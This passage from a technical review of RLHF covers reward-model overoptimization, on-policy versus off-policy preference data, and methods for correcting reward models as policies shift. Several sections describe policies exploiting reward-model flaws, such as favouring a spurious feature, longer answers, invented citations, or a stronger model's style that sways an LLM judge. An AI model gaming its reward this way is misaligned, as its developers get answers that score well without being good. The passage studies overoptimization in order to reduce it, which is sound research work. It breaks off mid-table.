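The same reward model can look excellent or mediocre depending on which pairs are in the test set. With N = 8, a reward model with the normally distributed errors described earlier correctly ranks 75% of random pairs and about 96% of best-versus-worst pairs, but only about 65% of pairs made from the best and second-best responses. A developer who tests on held-out best-versus-worst pairs will measure about 96% accuracy, while policy optimization increasingly depends on the closer comparisons.

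Accuracy can also fall during training even if the reward model's errors don't grow. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the reward model ranks 85% of pairs correctly. If the policy's responses become more alike, so that the standard deviation of their quality falls to 0.25, the same errors reduce accuracy to 65%. To find out whether the reward model itself has become worse, a developer would need to compare its accuracy before and after training on pairs with similar gaps in true quality.

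Even an unbiased average over random pairs can hide the most important errors. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model with a small training error can still lead to a policy with high regret (the shortfall from the best possible policy). Ackermann and colleagues cite this result as similar to their own motivation.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how a reward model can become less accurate as the policy changes. The starting model writes two responses 49% of the time each and a third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. If only the third response has that feature, at full strength, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model then correctly ranks 92% of random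 pairs of different responses from the starting model, but the optimal policy gets worse as the KL penalty weakens.

| KL penalty β | Share of the third response | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, the policy gains by writing the best response more often than the second best. With a weaker penalty, it mostly writes the worst response, which was initially too rare to affect the reward model's accuracy much.

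Held-out results are still useful for comparing reward models trained on the same kind of data. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstood optimization about equally well, whether that loss came from model size or from more data. Comparisons between reward models trained on different kinds of data are less reliable. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, using different mixtures of stored responses and new ones from the starting model, with all pairs labelled by ArmoRM. They also altered ArmoRM to give most responses similar scores while keeping its ranking. The table shows three of the five mixtures and the altered model.

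| Reward model | Accuracy on stored responses | Accuracy on the starting model's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the starting model | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 |
| Half from the starting model | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| All pairs stored | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

A benchmark built from the stored responses would rank the three mixtures in almost the reverse order of a test on responses the policy writes at the start of training. Razin and colleagues found that the policy learned poorly from reward models that were accurate only on stored responses, and that these models tended to cause overoptimization.

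The last row shows that even perfect accuracy isn't enough. Reward variance measures how much the reward model's scores vary across the responses the policy is likely to write. If the scores are nearly equal, the policy gets little information about which responses to make more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve true quality. A model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can still improve it quickly if it scores one good response much higher than everything else.

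The experiments used each reward model to train a 2.8B Pythia policy, after putting all the rewards on a common scale. The compressed model improved true quality much more slowly than several less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting model's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and including one built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy lowers the correlation with accuracy.

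Accuracy matters more the longer training continues. In the first two passes, even training on ArmoRM's original scores improved true quality more slowly than training on some of the learned rewards. With the learned rewards, however, true quality levelled off sooner and could decline. In another experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in learned reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise to match.

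The variance of the reward also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well at the start of training can become poor at guiding it later. This happens with best-of-N data even in the idealized case, because the log-quantile reward varies little among the best responses. With N = 8 and β = 0.1, its standard deviation is 7 over the starting model's responses but only about 0.1 over the optimal policy's. An error of half a point in the learned reward matters little at the start, but under the optimal policy it is larger than most of the differences the reward model has to detect.

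## Are the policy's own responses better training data than those of other models?

Razin and colleagues' reward models ranked the starting model's responses more accurately when trained on pairs from that model. But a policy that improves will eventually write better responses than the starting model usually does, and a stronger model can easily supply many responses of that quality. For a reward model trained on a few thousand pairs, the limited evidence favours the policy's own responses. For DPO, the better source depends on the policy, and a weak policy often learns more from other models' responses.

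### Reward models trained on a stronger model's answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources directly in *Chasing the Tail*. For each of 5,000 medical questions, they sampled two answers from the policy's starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and two from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. GPT-4.1 picked the better answer in each pair. The team trained one reward model on each set of pairs and a third on both sets, then used each to train a policy by reinforcement learning. They evaluated the trained policies by having GPT-4.1 compare their answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the fully trained version of the same model. They also used HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria curated by experts.

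| Reward model's training pairs | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model (starting model) | 10.8% | 0.1721 |
| Starting model's answers | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

The stronger model's answers produced the worst of the three trained policies on both measures. Adding them to the starting model's answers raised the win rate by 3.9 points but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemini's answers taught the reward model superficial features that can sway an LLM judge, rather than what makes a medical answer good.

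This is plausible, because GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs and judged the policies, so a policy could score higher by learning GPT-4.1's preferences. But the mixed set also seems to have contained twice as many pairs, and the team didn't train a reward model on 10,000 pairs from the starting model alone. With 1,000 test questions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even the 3.9-point gain could be partly due to chance.

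The two sources also differ in quality. Both answers in a Gemini pair are usually excellent, so that reward model's training data contained almost nothing like the answers the policy wrote at the start of training. Pairing a Gemini answer with one from the starting model would cover both levels of quality, but the reward model could tell the answers apart by style alone. This shortcut may be why the fixed pair of Qwen3 models produced such poor training data for reward models in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

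The result might be different with enough data. Zhang and colleagues point to successful reward models trained on far more responses from other models, up to 20 million samples. They see the problem as one of sample efficiency, which matters most in fields such as medicine, where large datasets are hard to find.

### Rubrics for telling very good answers apart

Zhang and colleagues wanted to use a stronger model's answers because their analysis shows that a reward model's errors among the best responses do the most harm. They assume that true quality and the learned reward are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the starting model's responses, so the reward model can misrank responses but can't change the overall spread of scores. The optimal policy under the KL penalty then weights each response by e^(score/β). At β = 0.1, a response with the top score gets about 22,000 times the weight of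 one with the bottom score.

Suppose the reward model reverses the order of the best 20% of responses and ranks the rest correctly. At β = 0.1, the average quality of the policy's responses is 0.85 instead of 0.90. At β = 0.02, it is 0.82 instead of 0.98. Reversing the worst 20% has almost no effect at either value of β.

The analysis also assumes that a response's score depends only on its true quality, so it leaves out biases that favour one of two equally good responses, such as a preference for Gemini's style. It describes the optimal policy but not how training reaches it. A policy that starts out writing poor answers also needs a reward that can tell poor answers apart.

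Instead of a reward model trained on pairs, the team uses a rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each question. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets. GPT-4.1 drafts the rubric, then adds or rewrites criteria to distinguish between two strong answers. The full version starts with 16 answers from frontier models and repeats this revision several times, each time using the two answers that score highest under the current rubric. During training, GPT-4.1 mini checks the policy's answers against the criteria.

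In one example, a young girl has chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. Two Gemini answers gave the same correct diagnosis, a blood clot behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric included criteria for urgent imaging and for mentioning other nerves the clot could affect. Only one answer met them, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. A policy earns little credit on criteria like these for merely sounding like Gemini.

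On the medical questions, rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote without seeing any answers led to a win rate of 21.7%, below the 26.8% for the reward model trained on the starting model's pairs. Refining the rubrics with one pair of Gemini 2.5 Pro answers raised the win rate to 26.5%, and the full version reached 34.4%, with a HealthBench score of 0.3513. Overoptimization still occurred, but later in training. The refined rubrics remained weak on close comparisons. They agreed with GPT-4.1 on 47.9% of answer pairs from Qwen3-8B, up from 40.3% for the first drafts, with ties counted as errors.

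It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rubrics themselves. GPT-4.1 mini graded every answer during training, whereas the other rewards came from an 8B model trained on a few thousand pairs. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on them.

### Reward models that don't match the policy

A reward model can also be a poor match for a policy for reasons other than the source of its training responses. On most prompts in *RewardBench 2*, a reward model has to pick the only correct response out of four. To test whether a high score predicts success in practice, the benchmark's developers had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score.

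The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The team used 17 reward models to train the Tülu 3 8B starting model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table covers 14 of the reward models, grouped by their underlying language model and training pairs.

| Built on | Training pairs | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Policy's score after PPO |
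|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | Tülu pairs, some with Skywork pairs added | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu | Skywork pairs only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu pairs, some with Skywork pairs added | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The other three reward models were trained on deliberately flipped labels. They scored 42 or less on the benchmark and led to policies that scored between 38.0 and 56.4. A low benchmark score was therefore a useful sign that the policy would be poor, but among decent reward models a higher score did not mean a better policy. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers, yet they barely improved the policy.

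The paper calls these mismatched reward models "off-policy", but the problem is different from training on other models' responses. One of the Llama-based reward models learned from the same Tülu pairs as several of the successful ones, but the policy trained with it scored only 56.4. Many of the responses in those pairs came from other models, so even the successful reward models had learned largely from off-policy data.

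The results for reward models trained only on Skywork pairs are harder to interpret, because that dataset differs in both prompts and responses. Adding Skywork pairs to the Tülu pairs did no harm, which suggests that the Skywork pairs lack something that the Tülu pairs contain.

The experiments don't show why the underlying language model matters so much. Reward models may produce scores on different scales, which would change the effective strength of the KL penalty. The gap remained when the team lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325, but that is a narrow range. All three reward models in *Chasing the Tail* had a similar mismatch, since they were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used to train a Qwen policy. The mismatch can't easily explain the differences between them, but it may have made all three less effective. *RewardBench 2* advises developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward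 model into their own pipeline instead of using the finished model.

### The case for on-policy data in direct training

Most studies of this question train a policy directly on preference pairs, usually with DPO. Their on-policy responses are often sampled from the starting model once, before training, so the data become somewhat off-policy as training proceeds.

Tajwar et al. (2024) and Tang et al. (2024) found that on-policy data generally worked better than off-policy data. Li and Khashabi (2025) point out in *SIMPLEMIX* that Tajwar et al. used a controlled setting unlike real alignment work, and that Tang et al. found on-policy data had the smallest advantage on general chat questions.

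*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) provides more recent support. The researchers used DPO to train a 3B and a 9B model on preference pairs in seven European languages. Each model wrote 64 responses per prompt, and a reward model paired the highest-scoring response with one that scored about two standard deviations below the mean. The trained models beat their original versions in 28 of 30 comparisons. The researchers report that these gains required on-policy data and that using other models' responses reduced the benefit. However, online training, in which the policy keeps generating new responses, did no better than collecting them once in advance.

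### When other models' responses work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the better source can change during training. They trained models with two rounds of DPO, drawing each round's pairs either from the current policy or from UltraFeedback's stored responses, which various other models had written. The same preference model labelled both kinds of pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

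| Source of pairs in each round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B (supervised fine-tuning only) | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

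Llama gained more from its own responses in every comparison. Zephyr did best with stored responses in the first round and its own in the second, finishing 14 points ahead of the version trained only on its own responses. Phi-2 did better with stored responses throughout, and training on its own responses made it worse in the first round. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B followed the same pattern as Phi-2.

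In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar split. They trained each policy on the best and worst of five responses, written either by the policy itself or by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Qwen's responses worked significantly better for a Mistral 7B model with little post-training. Two instruction-tuned models did better with their own responses, but the differences were small (48.1% against 46.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 68.4% against 65.8% for Gemma-2-9B). Zephyr is also a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, so the two clearest results in favour of other models' responses may not be fully independent.

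The choice of outside model can matter more than the choice between on-policy and off-policy data. Gemma reached 65.9% with responses from Llama 3.3 70B, but only 57.2% with responses from Athene, another 70B model.

### Quality and diversity

The simplest explanation for these results is that a policy should learn from whichever responses are better. Sun and colleagues turn this into a test that a developer can run before training. For each prompt, a preference model compares each of two policy responses with each of two stored ones. If the policy's responses win more than half of all comparisons, the policy should train on its own responses, and otherwise on the stored ones.

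Llama's responses won 62% of the comparisons before training, and Phi-2's won 23%. Zephyr's won 40% at first and 66% after a round of training on stored responses. Across five models with three starting points each, the test identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its responses then won 58% of the comparisons, but training on stored responses led to the larger gain. After an adjustment for length, they won only 46%, so the preference model may have been rewarding longer answers.

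Response quality isn't the only factor, however. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than the stored responses but less varied. The table shows how many points each source added to the win rate.

| Source of pairs | First round | Second round, after stored responses |
|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama's responses | 5.4 | 8.6 |
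| Zephyr's own responses | 5.6 | 12.5 |

The researchers propose that alignment has two stages. At first, the policy has learned little about what people prefer and needs varied examples, and later it needs good ones. This describes Zephyr's results reasonably well, but Zephyr is the only model that provides evidence for the role of diversity. Its results also show a weakness in the researchers' test, which measures only quality. Llama's responses would presumably have beaten Zephyr's easily at the start, so choosing data by the test would have meant using Llama's, yet they helped no more than Zephyr's own.

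Making a policy's own responses more varied does not easily replace using responses from other models. Li and Khashabi sampled four responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it on the best and worst. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3, which makes unlikely words more common, lowered the average reward of the responses, and the trained policy's win rate fell slightly, from 26.9% to 26.2%. Asking the model to write a different answer each time lowered the win rate to 21.4%. UltraFeedback's responses are varied because many models wrote them, some of them much stronger than the policy.

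### Objective and open-ended tasks

Li and Khashabi suspected that studies disagreed partly because they tested different tasks. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on either its own responses or UltraFeedback's, and broke down the AlpacaEval 2 results by type of question. Training on its own responses gave a win rate 5.7 points higher in mathematics and 7.0 points higher in coding, but 2.9 points lower in creative writing and 3.3 points lower in personal recommendations.

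The policy can learn a lot from comparing its correct and incorrect attempts at a maths problem, because the problem has a right answer. Open-ended requests have many good answers, and other models may write kinds of answer that the policy rarely produces. The measured differences are uncertain, though, and the three-point ones could easily be chance, because each category contains only a fraction of AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions.

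Averaged over all questions, the policy's own responses and stored responses performed nearly equally well, and an equal mix was better than either. On UltraFeedback prompts, Llama's win rate was 29.4% with the mix, 27.3% with its own responses and 27.9% with stored ones. The Tülu 3 starting model's win rate was 20.6% with the mix, 15.2% with its own responses and 14.2% with stored ones. Every method used the same number of pairs, so the gain doesn't come from extra data. The paper's headline improvement of 6.03 points matches the Tülu results alone, and the average over both models and both datasets is about 4.5 points.

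Keeping only the best 40% of the stored pairs improved the mix further. When Li and Khashabi trained on stored pairs alone, selecting those with the highest total reward usually worked better than selecting those with the widest quality gaps, the least similar responses or the responses the policy was most likely to write.

### How probable the responses are under the policy

Even a very good response can be hard to learn from if the policy would almost never write it. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) measured how likely each response was by averaging the log probability of its tokens under the starting model. They split a stored dataset into quarters by this average. DPO on the lowest quarter, where the average ranged from −1.03 to −0.36 (a typical token probability of 36% to 70%), gave significantly worse results than training on the rest.

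Part of the advantage of on-policy data may come from the training method. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with standard DPO and two other methods, fresh responses led to win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as stored responses did. They then updated the reference model at every step to match the policy from the step before, and limited how much any single token's probability ratio could affect the loss. With these changes, stored responses worked as well as fresh ones.

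The researchers derive the changes from prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities, but their experiments don't test whether people perceive a model's output this way. They also warn that the method won't work for every stored dataset, and they describe the link between probability and good results as an observed pattern that isn't guaranteed to hold.

A low average log-probability can also mean that many good answers are possible. If the policy chooses evenly between four words, each has a log-probability of −1.39, even though all four are typical of the policy. Wang and colleagues use a measure from earlier work that corrects for this. It divides each token's probability by the average probability of the tokens the policy would sample at that point, then takes the geometric mean over the response. Each word in the four-word example scores 1. Gemma's own responses scored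 0.91 on average, and Qwen2.5-72B's scored 0.54.

Their method, InCo-DPO, is meant to produce responses that are both good and probable. The stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens, and the policy writes the rest at a slightly lower temperature than usual. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Who writes the responses | Average reward | Average consistency with the policy | Win rate after DPO |
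|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% |
| Qwen begins, Gemma finishes | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% |

A few tokens from Qwen provided most of its advantage in reward, with almost no loss of consistency. With InCo-DPO, two responses per prompt worked about as well as five of the policy's own. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because the team searched for the best training settings for InCo-DPO but used recommended settings for on-policy data.

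The higher reward doesn't always mean a better answer. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma declined to describe a specific event, but when the response began with "A few years ago", it described one in detail. The second response received a higher reward, but if the prompt asked about a personal experience, the model had made the event up.

Developers can calculate either probability measure before paying for labels. For DPO, both measures are a sensible way to screen stored responses, provided that developers also check quality. Neither paper tests whether these measures predict how well a separate reward model will work. Improbable responses may harm a reward model less than they harm DPO, since some may resemble what the policy will write later in training.

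## How can a reward model be corrected after the policy has moved?

The most direct correction is to sample new responses from the current policy, have people compare them, and retrain the reward model. Because this is slow and expensive, researchers have tried giving some old preference pairs more weight or using the reward model to label new responses. These cheaper methods can adapt a reward model to the policy's new responses, but provide no new evidence about what people think of those responses.

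### Fresh labels on current responses

Anthropic's researchers began updating their reward models and policies about once a week in 2022, using new comparisons from crowdworkers. The earlier data had contained too few high-scoring responses, and the reward model was poorly calibrated for such responses. Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches for Llama 2 in 2023, and sampled responses from the latest chat model before each new round of tuning.

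Later pipelines differ in what they refresh. According to Ackermann and colleagues, Llama 3 went through several rounds of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, while *RLHF Workflow* (2024) repeatedly samples new responses but labels them with a pretrained reward model. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes build their preference pairs before DPO begins.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal version of repeated labelling, in which the reward model trains on all the pairs collected so far. The training loss also includes a bonus for reward functions under which some policy could score very well, so among rewards that fit the data about equally well, training favours the more optimistic ones. The policy then generates responses of uncertain quality, and the next labels show whether the optimism was justified.

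*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that repeated updates to the reward model reduce distribution shift but give the policy a moving target and create a feedback loop between the two models. For example, if the policy learns to put an invented citation in every answer, both responses in each new pair will contain one, and the labels won't show that people dislike them.

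### Four rounds of RLHF

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how overoptimization changes over four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a 410M Pythia policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7B gold reward model labelled them. The researchers trained a 70M reward model on these labels and used it to train the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next, and ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

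| What carries over | Options tested | Best option with the 70M reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Latest round only, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds |
| Reward models | Latest only, an ensemble, or averaged weights | Little difference |
| Policy | Restart from the starting model, continue from the last policy, or start in between | Restart from the starting model |

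In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the starting model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, no matter how the team combined the pairs. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The version that kept only the latest pairs is the most informative about distribution shift. Its reward model trained on 1,000 pairs in every round, so more data can't explain its improvement. Keeping the pairs from all rounds worked better still, but that reward model had 4,000 pairs by the fourth round. The comparison doesn't include 4,000 pairs from the starting model alone, so the results don't show how much of the extra gain came from the variety of the pairs and how much from their number. Old pairs may also help because some of their responses lack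 flaws that the current policy has picked up.

Each refresh improved the reward model only over a limited range of policy change. Wolf and colleagues compared the distributions of learned and gold rewards as the policy trained. The distributions became more similar as the policy approached the one used to generate the latest pairs, then diverged again as it moved further.

A better reward model couldn't always repair a damaged policy. When the team continued training from the last policy, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between the old and new policies led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs didn't recover. A policy whose outputs have become less varied may rarely produce the better responses that a corrected reward model would score highly.

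These experiments used small models, random pairs and labels from a gold reward model with no human disagreement. With best-of-N pairs, a refresh would also change the reward scale. Suppose the policy now writes only responses from the starting model's top 1%. Responses at quantiles 0.991 and 0.999 of the starting model are then at quantiles 0.1 and 0.9 of the new policy. With N = 8, their log-quantile rewards differ by 0.06 on the old scale and 15.4 on the new one. Fresh pairs can therefore restore reward differences between good responses that were very small with the old pairs.

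Combining best-of-N pairs from several rounds mixes these scales. With an accurate selector, the pairs from every round imply the same ranking, but the size of the learned reward gaps depends on how many pairs each round contributes. Fresh human labels avoid this problem because the share of people who prefer each response in a pair doesn't depend on which policy generated the pair.

### Reweighting old pairs

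Ackermann and colleagues propose a correction that needs no new responses or labels. They weight each old pair by how many times as likely the current policy πᵢ is to produce it as the starting model π₁ was:

w = [ πᵢ(y⁺|x) · πᵢ(y⁻|x) ] / [ π₁(y⁺|x) · π₁(y⁻|x) ]

Each old preference pair can be weighted by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. The probabilities of the prompt and the label don't depend on the policy, so they cancel. If training has made one response three times as likely and the other half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. The average weighted loss on old pairs then equals the average ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy. This removes the inconsistency that a misspecified reward model otherwise has when the policy moves.

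Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, works in stages.

1. Train the reward model on labelled pairs from the starting model.
2. Train the policy against it for 100,000 samples.
3. Calculate the weights of the old pairs under the new policy, and retrain the reward model with them.
4. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty, reset PPO's value function and optimizer, and return to step 2.

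A Skywork reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs and judged the trained policies against reference responses. The table shows win rates after three stages.

| Task and policy | Standard training | Reweighting method |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
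| Short chat answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, and the others use one. The 6.9B run used GRPO, and the others used PPO, a related algorithm. The largest gain may partly reflect a poor baseline, since DPO reached 64.8% with the same 2.8B model. Total training time for Pythia 1B rose by about a fifth, from 549 to 653 minutes. The gain also held when GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the labels and judged the results (from 57.0% to 70.4%).

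### How much the weights contribute

Exact weights would be almost useless for a policy that had moved this far, because a handful of pairs would receive nearly all the weight. If the logarithms of the probability ratios are normally distributed, the 278,000 pairs are equivalent to about 93 equally weighted pairs when the policy is 2 nats from the starting model, and to fewer than two at 3 nats.

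Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A density ratio of e⁵⁰ becomes e^0.05, or about 1.05, and a ratio of e⁻⁵⁰ becomes about 0.95. The main experiments also replace the starting model's density in the denominator with a mixture that includes 10% of the current policy's density. By the paper's formula, this limits any weight to 10 before flattening and to 1.002 afterwards. The loss used to retrain the reward model is therefore almost the same as it would be with unweighted pairs.

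An ablation on summaries with Pythia 1B tests some of the other changes.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value function and optimizer resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference, with the original reward model unchanged, accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The other 4.2 points were measured on a single seed, and win rates in the main experiment had a standard deviation of about 2 to 3 points between seeds. The paper reports no run that retrains the reward model without weighting. Retraining alone could help, since a policy that exploits one reward model's quirks may score lower under another.

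The test of different exponents also gives little evidence that the weights help. Using two stages and a slightly different Pythia model, the researchers got win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% with exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 64.4% for standard PPO. An exponent of 0.03 turns a ratio of e⁵⁰ into 4.5, so the weights vary far more than at 0.001, but the policy was no better. Reweighting therefore probably explains only a small part of the gains in the language-model experiments. The clearest evidence for reweighting is the researchers' two-dimensional example, in which they used unflattened weights and the reward model regained its accuracy near the current policy.

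A moving reference weakens the KL penalty. If each stage reaches its optimum with the same reward r, the first produces a policy proportional to π₁ · exp(r/β). The second uses that policy as its reference, so its result is proportional to π₁ · exp(2r/β). Three such stages are equivalent to one stage with a third of the original β. Real stages stop short of the optimum, so moving the reference isn't equivalent to lowering β in practice. Lowering β in standard PPO improved its results, but not to the level of the full method. Ackermann and colleagues note that *ProRL* (2025) independently proposed moving the reference, under the name "reference resets".

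Moving the reference does not make the reward model more accurate. If the reward model overrates long answers, each change of reference lets the policy move further towards them.

### Weights for best-of-N pairs

The weight formula assumes two independent responses from the starting model, with no selection among samples. Extending it to best-of-N pairs is an inference from Ackermann and colleagues' argument, not a result in their paper.

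Let F₁(y) be the share of the starting model's responses to a prompt that the selector ranks below y. If there are no ties and both responses come from the same N candidates, the pairs have these densities:

best versus random: N · π₁(y⁺) π₁(y⁻) · F₁(y⁺)^(N−2)

best versus worst: N(N − 1) · π₁(y⁺) π₁(y⁻) · ( F₁(y⁺) − F₁(y⁻) )^(N−2)

The last factor in each line is the probability that the other N − 2 candidates all rank below the winner, for best-versus-random pairs, or between the winner and the loser, for best-versus-worst pairs. At N = 2 the factor is 1, and the original formula applies.

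To make old pairs represent two random responses from the current policy, a developer would have to divide Ackermann and colleagues' weight by the selection factor. For best-versus-random pairs with N = 8, this division multiplies the weight by about 60 times as much when the winner was at the median as when it was at the 99th percentile. To represent new best-of-N pairs instead, the developer would also multiply by the selection factor calculated for the current policy.

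Once the policy has improved, leaving out the correction does little harm if the data are best-versus-random pairs. If most of the policy's responses would have ranked above the starting model's 90th percentile, the selection factor for pairs of those responses lies between 0.53 and 1. For best-versus-worst pairs, the factor is 0.89 when the two responses are at quantiles 0.01 and 0.99, but about 0.000000004 when they are at 0.95 and 0.99. Pairs as close as the second would need enormous weights, but a dataset of ordinary size won't contain any to reweight.

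Calculating F₁ requires the selector's scores for many responses to each prompt. A simpler solution is to store all N candidates and their scores. Any two randomly chosen candidates are independent draws from the starting model, so the developer can form new pairs, label each pair with the stored scores and use the original formula. This restores comparisons between good responses, but it keeps the selector's errors, which weighting cannot correct.

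The formula also requires the probability of each response under the model that wrote it. Developers often can't calculate this probability for responses from commercial models.

### Matching new responses to old ones

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses new responses without labels. Its method, DIAL, adds a second output, called a critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to distinguish labelled old responses from unlabelled new ones, while the underlying language model learns internal representations that make this as hard as possible. At the same time, the reward output trains on the old preference labels. If the old and new responses end up with similar representations, the reward model can apply what it learned from the old responses to the new ones.

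The researchers mainly tested DIAL on transfers between kinds of text, such as from English to Korean, but they also applied it during PPO. After each pass through the data, they sampled responses from the updated policy and adapted the reward model to them. The prompts came from XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. Over three seeds, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. This is a promising result on a narrow task where the correct behaviour is either to comply or to refuse.

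DIAL gets all its information about human preferences from the old labels. Wu and Choudhury prove that the reward model's error on new responses is at most its error on old ones plus a term that grows with the distance between the two distributions. The theorem assumes that the reward model's scores change smoothly between similar responses, but the bound also depends on people's preferences changing smoothly. If the new responses differ only slightly from the old ones but people rank them in the opposite order, the bound fails.

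In the earlier example about length, longer answers are better among the old responses (100 to 300 words) but worse among the new ones (500 to 700 words). DIAL could match 500 words with 100 and 700 with 300, which would reverse the correct ranking. Matching 500 with 300 and 700 with 100 would give the right ranking, but the unlabelled answers don't indicate that this matching is the correct one. The paper describes a similar shortcut, in which a model meant to find the odd one out matches fruit with vegetables and learns to reject a category instead.

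Matching whole distributions is also risky when response quality has changed. If the old data contain equal numbers of good and bad responses but the policy now produces mostly good ones, making the two sets indistinguishable may force some good responses to resemble bad ones.

### Reward models that label new responses themselves

Another approach is to label new responses with the models already in use. An earlier method by Lang, Huang and Li (2024) samples several responses from the policy, groups those with the same meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as preferred over one from another group. These labels favour the policy's most common answer. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method, it did worse than standard PPO in three of four comparisons.

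*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) introduces R2M, a method that lets the reward model use the policy's internal activations as well as the text. R2M adds a small attention module that takes the activations from the policy's last layer as input. At each training step, the reward model scores a group of responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become a new training pair. Only the attention module and the final scoring layer are trained on these pairs, which keeps the amount of computation low.

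The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with an algorithm called RLOO.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
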